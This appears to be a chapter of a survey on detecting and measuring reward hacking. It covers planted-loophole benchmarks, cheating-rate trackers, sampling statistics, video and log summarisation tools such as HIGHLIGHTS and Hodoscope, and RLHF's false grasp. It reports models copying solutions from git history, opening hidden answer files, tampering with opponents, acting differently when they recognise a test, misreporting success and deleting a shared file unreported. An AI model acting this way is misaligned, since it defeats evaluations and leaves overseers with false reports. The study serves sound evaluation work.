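When rerunning is impractical, testers can count successes that involved cheating as failures. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 logs of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Counting those passes as failures lowers the rate to 26.1 percent. This probably understates what the models could do without cheating, since a model that looked up an answer might otherwise have worked it out.

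For programming tasks, the obvious second measurement is *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees. A program that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests should fail them. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with a check for edited test files and with a judge model, and found that the held-out tests improved detection only minimally. One likely difficulty is that a genuine attempt with a bug also fails held-out tests.

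### Mean speed against commute time

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt systematically compared proxy and true rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and recorded the true reward separately.

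They then made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions or more accurate observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The table gives the results for larger networks.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
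| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |

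In the version that uses mean speed as a proxy for commute time, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. Stopping kept the mean speed higher, because a merging car slows the more numerous cars already on the highway.

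An example with invented numbers shows how average speed and average travel time can both rise. Nine cars are on a one-kilometer stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the nine travel at 25 meters per second and take 40 seconds, while the tenth is still waiting when the simulation ends after 600 seconds.

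$$\text{mean speed} = \frac{9 \times 25 + 0}{10} = 22.5 \text{ m/s}, \qquad \text{mean commute} \geq \frac{9 \times 40 + 600}{10} = 96 \text{ s}$$

Mean speed rises by an eighth, but mean commute time nearly doubles. This happens because a stationary car contributes zero to the mean speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. An agent trained on mean speed can therefore leave one car stopped indefinitely and lose only a small, fixed amount of reward.

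Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions*. A team that had tracked the true reward of its smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong, and a trend line through those results would not have predicted the stopped car. The true reward therefore has to be measured again for every new agent.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a hacking agent without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared an unknown policy with a trusted one. At each step of a rollout, a detector calculated the distance between the two policies' probabilities for the next action, then took the mean or range of those distances. The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Detectors came close to 90 percent on some tests,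 but every one fell below 60 percent on at least one test. These distances are a poor guide because a harmless change of style can alter many actions, while a harmful change, such as stopping on a ramp, may alter only a few.

Those networks were tiny by today's standards, and the work is now of interest mostly for its method. *Correlated Proxies* later reused the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations, but compared agents by the situations they reach instead of the actions they choose. The original method requires someone to be able to compute the true reward. This limit became pressing once language models started doing open-ended work, because nobody has a formula for whether a model repaired software the way its owner wanted.

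### Environments with planted loopholes

One way to measure reward hacking is to plant a loophole and record whether the agent uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), using TextArena, a collection of text-based games. They gave the agent a mock file system alongside each game and used software to check every command. For each planted hack, the designers write a function $h$ of the current observation and the action that equals 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise, so no person or judge model has to interpret the log.

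The benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, has four kinds of hack. In single-player games, the agent can open a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in source code it can read. In two-player games, it can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what its opponent sees.

Agents play several games in a row and remember the earlier ones. The *hack rate* is the share of these series in which the agent triggers at least one hack. The *hack-free win rate* is the chance of winning a game, counting only games without a hack:

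$$\text{hack-free win rate} = P(\text{win} \mid \text{no hack in that game})$$

The hack-free win rate and the hack rate measure skill and cheating separately, whereas an ordinary win rate would mix them. Among the twelve models on the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average hack-free win rate, 58.3 percent, with a hack rate of 9.5 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast won 50.7 percent of its hack-free games and hacked in 28.5 percent of its series.

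The averages hide large differences between hacks. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution in 56.3 percent of series but never tampered with its opponent's input. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10 percent and read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution but exploited the planted bug in 28 percent, so a tester who planted only the solution file would have found no hacking by GPT-5.4. Each model played only five series per game, so small differences between models mean little.

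Hack rates from series of different lengths are not comparable, because a longer series gives an agent more chances to hack. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of Wordle, Roth and colleagues found that models often needed several games to discover the hack and then almost always used it again, which a test of single games would have missed. They also found that most models hacked more as the games got harder. Removing the hacked games may therefore leave the easier ones, which would inflate the hack-free win rate of a model that hacks often. The software also flags any read of the solution file, whether the agent was looking for the answer or opening every file it could find.

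Other benchmarks apply the same idea to practical work. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) give agents machine-learning tasks in a fresh workspace and log which files they open and change, so that tampering with the scoring code or reading the test data leaves a record. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) moves the planted hacks into real terminal and coding tasks.

A planted loophole measures hacking only if the agent treats it like a real one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which the post calls tentative, in an environment with a planted temptation. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also exploited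 an unplanted flaw in an ordinary coding task. A low hack rate from a model that can recognize a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### What counts as a cheating run

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

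The meaning of these rates depends on which runs count as cheating. Faisal lists three kinds: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Software could detect most tampering by checking files. Deciding whether an agent undermined a goal requires a judgment about what the user wanted, and Faisal does not report who or what makes that judgment. Until a reader knows that, it is safer to treat the rates as the result of a grading process with its own errors than as a count of events, which is what TextArena's hack rate is.

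The confidence intervals are also wide. The one for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, almost up to Gemini 4 Neon's score. The tracker is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than Opus 5.5 in these scenarios, but it only weakly supports ranking models a few points apart.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a judge model to find such runs and treats the result as a lower bound. An agent that undermines its user's goal without breaking a stated rule could count as cheating under Gray Swan's definition but not under AISI's. Hoang's chess result shows how much a definition can matter, since including one in the prompt cut the rate of engine use from 100 percent to zero.

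### Averages over a few training runs

All of these rates describe finished models. Researchers who want to know whether a training method produces agents that reward hack must also account for variation between its training runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, measured how much this matters. Papers at the time often compared algorithms on a handful of training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The summary scores varied so much between samples that some apparent advances could have been luck. Like Clary and colleagues, they recommended publishing the whole distribution of scores. They also recommended confidence intervals and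 the *interquartile mean*, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

The interquartile mean suits a comparison of algorithms but is a bad choice in a search for exploits. A run in which the agent found something like the Q\*bert bug would score far above the others, and the interquartile mean would exclude it.

The same reasoning applies to videos. Suppose a researcher trains $n$ agents and records $m$ episodes of each. If $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between agents and $\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}$ the variance between episodes of one agent, the variance of the overall average is

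$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{nm}$$

With one agent, $n = 1$, and extra episodes shrink only the second term. A thousand videos of that agent still sample only one training run. If three in ten runs of a method end in an exploit, a researcher who trains once has a 70 percent chance of getting an agent without one, and watching more episodes of that agent would not reveal the problem. With five runs, the chance that none ends in an exploit falls to about 17 percent.

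This matters when a paper shows a few clips from its best run and concludes that the method is safe, but not to someone who only has to approve one particular agent.

### What counting catches and what it misses

Measurement works better than watching for faults that are too rare or too slight to notice. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2 percent of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in a similar share. Someone who opened ten sessions at random would most likely see neither.

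Small biases are even harder to see. If a robot should pass obstacles equally often on each side but passes on the left 52 percent of the time, no viewer will notice. Detecting the bias by counting takes about 2,500 passes, the number at which 52 percent is two standard errors from an even split. Slow drifts are also hard to see. If an exploit's frequency rises from 1 to 5 percent over forty saved versions of an agent, the videos from any two consecutive versions look the same.

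A person can also see a fault and dismiss it. When an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and blamed bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

Counters miss faults that nobody thought to count. Kouremetis found that stricter prompts reduced cheating but also shifted it from searching the web toward probing the test's own infrastructure. A tester who counted only web searches would have overestimated the improvement. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion still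 increased free disk space, the natural measure of success.

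## Choosing which episodes to watch, and how many

Counters miss faults that nobody thought to count, so inspectors still need to watch some episodes without deciding in advance what to look for. What they can conclude, particularly when they find nothing, depends on how many episodes they watch and how they choose them.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an agent uses an exploit in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, and a viewer watches $n$ random ones. Each episode has a chance of $1-p$ of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is

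$$P(\text{no exploit in } n \text{ episodes}) = (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ were large, a clean sample would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would give a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that survives, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

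The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean episodes watched | Highest exploit rate still plausible | Chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1 percent of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 95% |

An agent that uses an exploit in one episode out of eight has about a 7 percent chance of showing none in twenty randomly chosen videos. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1 percent of episodes, a viewer must watch 299 episodes.

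These figures rest on four assumptions:

- The episodes are a random sample of the conditions that the claim is about. Clean episodes from the training levels put no bound on the exploit rate in new ones.
- The episodes are independent. If a tester runs 20 coding tasks 15 times each, and a loophole exists only in some tasks, the 300 logs may reveal little more about other tasks than 20 logs would.
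- The agent stays the same. Further training makes the old sample out of date.
- The viewer recognizes the exploit every time it appears.

The last assumption is often false. If the viewer spots the exploit with probability $d$ whenever it occurs, the bound becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

A viewer who spots the exploit half the time it appears ($d = 0.5$) needs 598 episodes instead of 299, and 20 episodes in which that viewer sees no exploit are consistent with an exploit rate of up to 27.8 percent. If the viewer cannot recognize the exploit, $d$ is zero and watching more episodes will not help. Experimenters can estimate $d$ by planting a flaw in an agent and counting how many viewers find it.

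Dividing a sample into groups can quickly leave few episodes in each. For example, *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for a user, reviewed 200 episodes drawn at random from its main evaluation. One researcher read some of them without a fixed scheme, listed behaviors to look for, and annotated all 200, and a second researcher checked the annotations. If a behavior appeared in none of the 200, the upper bound on its overall rate would be 1.5 percent. But the sample covered five families of models under two conditions. If the episodes were evenly divided, each family had 40, for a bound of 7.2 percent, and 20 under each condition, which brings the bound back to 13.9 percent.

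For catastrophic failures, even a rate of 1 percent is far too high. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers the harm of one at-fault accident greater than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs a crash rate below one in 100 million miles. By the formula above, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show this with 95 percent confidence.

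### Choosing episodes on purpose

Viewers can find faults faster if they look where faults are likely. Each way of choosing favors some faults over others.

| Episodes chosen | Faults it favors | Faults it tends to miss | Does a clean result bound the overall rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Common ones | Rare ones | Yes |
| Highest return | Exploits that pay unusually well | Failed attempts, and exploits with ordinary scores | No |
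| Lowest return | Harmful failures and failed attempts to cheat | Successful exploits | No |
| Tasks with the most variable results | Tricks the agent tries at the limit of its ability | Exploits that work every time | No |
| Several checkpoints and training runs | Exploits that only some versions have | Rare exploits in any one version | Only for each version, if its episodes are random |
| Adversarial search | Rare failures that software can recognize | Failures that nobody has defined | Not without a correction for the selection |

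Faults can occur at both ends of the range of returns, as with METR's high-scoring cheats and the web agent that leaked credit card details. Watching a few episodes from each end and a few from the middle will show more kinds of behavior than watching only the highest-scoring ones.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, came across reward hacking while looking for hard coding tasks to use in training and evaluation. He had models attempt each task repeatedly and measured how much the reward varied. If the reward is pass or fail and the agent passes with probability $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is zero when the agent always passes or always fails and greatest when it passes half the time. Gui then read the logs of the high-variance tasks to learn how the models approached them, and found models searching the project's stored history for the finished solution.

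Gui followed this up on 20 difficult tasks, after removing the later history and blocking the network so that there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The models typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later versions of the code, then for deleted versions in the underlying storage, and then across the rest of the disk. Like o3's failed attempts at cheating, these searches could not raise the models' scores.

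Gui thinks the models learned this behavior as a shortcut in training environments where the answer was available. The logs are consistent with this, but they do not record how the models were trained. They also do not show how often models search for answers in everyday programming, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke it.

Watching episodes from several *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent saved during training, can show when an exploit appeared. The viewer may then be able to connect the exploit to a change in the reward or the environment. Judging the training method itself requires episodes from several training runs, just as it requires scores from several runs.

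None of these selection methods gives the overall rate of a behavior. Suppose a viewer watches the 20 highest-scoring episodes out of 10,000 and finds an exploit in ten of them. The exploit might occur only in those ten, a rate of 0.1 percent, or also in every unwatched episode, a rate of 99.9 percent. Even if all 20 were clean, an exploit that earns ordinary scores could be common among the rest. Episodes selected this way can prove that an exploit exists, but showing that exploits are rare requires a random sample or a record of how likely each episode was to be chosen.

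### Adversarial search for failures

Uesato and colleagues used software to choose the situations in which to test an agent. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would have needed roughly 330,000 random episodes, more than the 300,000 used to train it, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall.

To find falls sooner, Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. The method has three steps:

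1. During training, record the starting position of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from a starting position $x$.
3. Generate many starting positions at random, run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat with new positions until it fails.

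They tested this on five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a simulated car, and counted the episodes needed to find a first failure. For the humanoids, the median dropped from 110,000 with random testing to 33. For the cars, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it dropped from about 1,000 to 5. Finding a humanoid's fall took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

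They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the finished agent from every starting position that had caused a failure in training. For the humanoids, this reduced the median to about 10,000 episodes. But an agent can learn to handle those positions without becoming safe elsewhere. One of the five humanoids passed all of them but could still fail from others.

Adversarial search produces a misleadingly high failure rate if the tester simply counts the failures. The correction is to weight each episode by how much the search favored it. If a starting position $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$ in normal use and $q(x)$ in the test, and $C$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

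$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, C_t$$

Suppose that 1 percent of starting positions in normal use are hard, and a tester runs 50 episodes from hard positions and 50 from easy ones. The agent fails in ten of the hard episodes and none of the easy ones, so the raw failure rate is 10 percent. But hard positions are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts for only one-fiftieth, and the estimated failure rate in normal use is 0.2 percent.

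That estimate depends heavily on the easy episodes. Fifty easy episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent, and easy positions make up 99 percent of normal use, so the true overall rate could be far above 0.2 percent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor wrongly rates some positions as safe, the search will seldom test them and will often underestimate the risk. They suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

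With these weights, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence. Random testing needed about 510,000. In another experiment, they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. The agent chosen by the weighted search was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

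The search works only if software can recognize a failure. Here that was easy, because the humanoid's head dropped below a certain height or the car touched a wall. The predictor can't learn to find an exploit that nobody has described. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. This is reasonable for a loss of balance but less so for reward hacking, since an agent may discover an exploit late in training.

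### HIGHLIGHTS

Even within a single episode, much of the recording may be uninformative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a program that cuts an agent's episodes down to a short video of its most important moments. It relies on the agent's *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst available actions:

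$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A car approaching its highway exit is in an important state because missing the exit means a long detour, while a car that can reach its destination equally quickly by either of two streets is in an unimportant one.

The program runs the agent for 50 episodes and keeps five clips. Whenever the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one kept so far, the program replaces that state's clip with one showing the new state and what happened just before and after it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, so that the video does not show five versions of the same event.

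Amir and Amir tested the videos with three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched videos of two agents with the scores hidden and chose which one should play for them, and they earned a bonus if they picked the better player.

In the first study, with 40 people, participants did worst with clips from the start of play, which is what someone sees by watching only the first minute of an episode. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with these opening clips, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when the best agent was compared with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some participants expected it to die soon.

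A second study, with 48 people, found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most when the agents were close in skill. People's odds of telling the 200-episode agent from the 400-episode agent were about four times higher with it than with basic HIGHLIGHTS. In both studies, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

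HIGHLIGHTS does not always beat random clips. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify what agents prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. People did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips in Pac-Man (159 participants), but not in a highway simulation (127 participants). In both, people did better with still images and a bar chart showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from an action. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway simulation allowed too little variety in behavior for the choice of clips to matter much.

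All three studies were about skill or priorities, and none tested whether HIGHLIGHTS helps people notice reward hacking. It may do this poorly because it measures importance with the agent's own Q-values, so a mistake in those values affects both what the agent does and what the video shows.

Suppose a car approaches an icy bridge. With accurate values, braking might be worth 50 and keeping speed −50, which gives the state an importance of 100. An agent that has not learned about ice might value braking at 50 and keeping speed at 52. It will keep its speed, and because the importance is only 2, HIGHLIGHTS will leave the bridge out of the video. The agent's wrong value for keeping speed causes both the mistake and its omission from the video. Amir and Amir warn that poor agents may not recognize the states that people consider important, and propose combining the judgments of several agents.

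Accurate Q-values would not solve this problem for a reward-hacking agent, because they predict the proxy reward. If the CoastRunners agent loses no points for ramming another boat, a collision adds nothing to a state's importance. The summary would probably include an exploit that earns many points in one move, but it might omit an unsafe habit that doesn't affect the reward. HIGHLIGHTS also needs an agent that calculates Q-values, which most language-model agents do not.

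Viewers must then generalize from the clips to situations they have not seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, considered two ways of doing this. A viewer may infer the agent's goal and work out how to pursue it, or may expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar states. In simulations, clips chosen for one kind of viewer were usually less useful to the other. A study with 147 participants suggested that people switch between the two methods depending on the task. Two careful viewers could therefore watch the same clips and make different predictions.

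### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, so it can make two different agents look alike. If both reach the same dangerous crossing and handle it correctly, both videos may show the crossing and omit the places where the agents differ. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) looks for those places directly.

Their program lets one agent, the leader, play the game, and at every step asks the other agent what it would do. When the answers differ, the program lets the second agent go its own way for a few steps, records the result, and returns to the point of disagreement. It ranks each disagreement by how far apart the outcomes are:

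$$\text{importance} = \left| V(s_{\text{leader}}) - V(s_{\text{other}}) \right|$$

Here $s_{\text{leader}}$ and $s_{\text{other}}$ are the states the two agents reach after those few steps, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, first put on a common scale. A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or the right scores low if the car ends up in the same place either way. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which situations arise.

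Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 50,000 and 55,000. In all three comparisons, people who watched clips of the agents disagreeing identified the better player significantly more often than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs.

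In a second study, 45 people judged which of two highway-driving agents gave more priority to a given trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement videos led to significantly better judgments than HIGHLIGHTS videos in one of the comparisons, largely because HIGHLIGHTS happened to pick only clips in which one of the cars was in the bottom lane. Amitai and Amir conclude only that their method is at least as good as HIGHLIGHTS for this task.

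An inspector would naturally use this to compare a new agent with an older one that people have already examined. The video would mostly show what has changed. It would not show a fault that both agents share, and it might rank a harmful change low if neither agent's value estimates reflect the harm.

### Video against text

A written summary can cover more episodes than a viewer has time to watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used software to describe every observation and action from 50 episodes in plain words, then used a language model to summarize the agent's behavior. A study of 192 people compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The agents moved around a simple grid, looking for a key to unlock a door.

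Most participants (75.5 percent) preferred the text. But when they had to match a summary to one of three agents, there was no significant difference between text and video on any of the three questions.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. An inspector should be cautious about these explanations, because the language model had only a record of what the agent observed and did, so any reasons it gave were inferences, just as a viewer's would be. Experts agreed with most of the points in the summaries, but all three who reviewed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls. Admoni and colleagues say the language model may have invented it. Videos don't add events that never happened, though they can leave out important ones.

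### Comparing groups of logs with Hodoscope

In a language-model agent's log, the evidence may be a single line. The benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) contains 169 logs with reward hacking, most of it inserted by researchers. The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a hack. A reviewer who read 20 of those commands at random would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing the hack.

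Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, therefore help reviewers choose individual actions instead of whole episodes. Their tool, also called Hodoscope, needs no description of the misbehavior in advance. It looks for actions that are common in one group of logs and uncommon in others. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or the same model on different tasks. Hodoscope works in four steps:

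1. **Summarize.** A language model describes each action in about 20 words, covering what the agent did and the apparent purpose. It leaves out names specific to the project, so that reading a file in one project gets nearly the same description as reading a file in another.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each description into a long list of numbers, and similar descriptions get similar numbers. The tool then flattens these lists into a two-dimensional map on which similar actions lie close together.
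3. **Subtract.** For each group $g$, the tool estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map, $\hat f_g(x)$. It then subtracts the average density of the other $K-1$ groups:

$$\Delta_g(x) = \hat f_g(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(x)$$

4. **Review.** A person reads actions from the areas where $\Delta_g$ is high and decides whether they are a problem. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favors distinctive actions that lie far from those already on the list.

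Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed exploit. They used three sets of logs:

- On Commit0, where agents rewrite code that the benchmark has removed from a project, they compared the model MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 others.
- On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's logs with its logs from the original, solvable tasks.
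- On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported software faults, they compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others.

| Logs | Share of actions that were confirmed exploits | First exploit with Hodoscope | Without subtracting other groups | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st action | 1st | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 62nd | 91st |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 4th | 29th |

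If a fraction $p$ of actions are exploits, a reviewer reading at random should expect to read around $1/p$ actions to find the first one, and the random results roughly match this. Hodoscope cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, a version that favored the densest parts of the group's own map did almost as well, because the exploits formed a conspicuous cluster.

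These ranks also depend on the reviewer picking the right group. Someone who did not know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect would need to read the start of several lists. That is still little work, since Zhong and colleagues report that each of their investigations took under ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

### Copying answers from a project's history

The Commit0 exploit was new. Programmers use a tool called Git to keep every earlier version of a project. Commit0's designers had removed code from the current version without erasing it from the history. Hodoscope's map showed an unusual cluster of Git commands from MiniMax-M2.5. When the researchers read some of them, they saw the agent find the original code in the history and copy it back.

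The benchmark's maintainers erased the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the published scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the others lost two each. Chance could partly explain a loss of two tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in MiniMax-M2.5's score, because copying is visible in the logs.

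The SWE-bench exploit was the same trick, and people already knew about it. Zhong and colleagues used it to check whether Hodoscope would find it again without being told what to look for. Other benchmarks have had the same leak:

- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a manual inspection of SWE-bench Multilingual, which found that the official fixes were still in the history of projects in languages other than Python. After the researchers removed them, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.
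- In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing later history from SWE-Bench-Pro reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45 to 50.58 percent. The model had used one particular command to display the official fix in only 4.67 percent of tasks, so a count of that command alone might have underestimated the effect.

A distinctive action can still be honest. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to repair a bug that had returned after an earlier fix. The agent searched the history for that fix and copied it almost line for line. The paper calls this a perfectly reasonable strategy that a human developer would also use, and criticizes the benchmark for including the answer. Gui likewise counts a routine look through the full history as honest work, but not a targeted search for the fix. In Hodoscope,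 the reviewer makes this decision. Zhong and colleagues did not want to leave it to a judge model, because Claude Opus 4.6 had described the history search as routine until they explained the exploit.

### When every group does the same thing

Hodoscope's main limit is that it needs a comparison group that behaves differently. If every model uses an exploit equally often, subtracting one group's behavior from another's hides the exploit. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) show in *Shortcutting the Fix* that this can happen. They tested three models on two programming benchmarks and used a panel of judge models to look for attempts to obtain the solution from the internet, the project's history, memory or elsewhere. With ordinary instructions, the judges flagged between 55 and 91 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Comparing these models with one another might reveal which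 shortcut each used most, but could easily hide that all of them took shortcuts.

A reviewer could get the missing contrast by changing the instructions and comparing each model with itself. When Ludwig and colleagues told the same models to build their own solutions and avoid outside answers, the judges flagged at most 14.2 percent of runs. To make this comparison, the reviewer must already suspect the shortcut, or at least guess which instruction might change the agent's behavior.

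A reviewer may also miss very rare exploits, even with a suitable comparison group, because an exploit that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster on the map.

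## What a recording can hide

A viewer can pick the right episode and still draw the wrong conclusion, because a recording contains only part of what happened. OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human approval instead of a programmed reward. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

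### How approval trained a false grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and software cuts short clips from its rollouts, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
3. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards it predicts.

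If $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total reward that the model predicts for a clip $\sigma$, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma_2)}}$$

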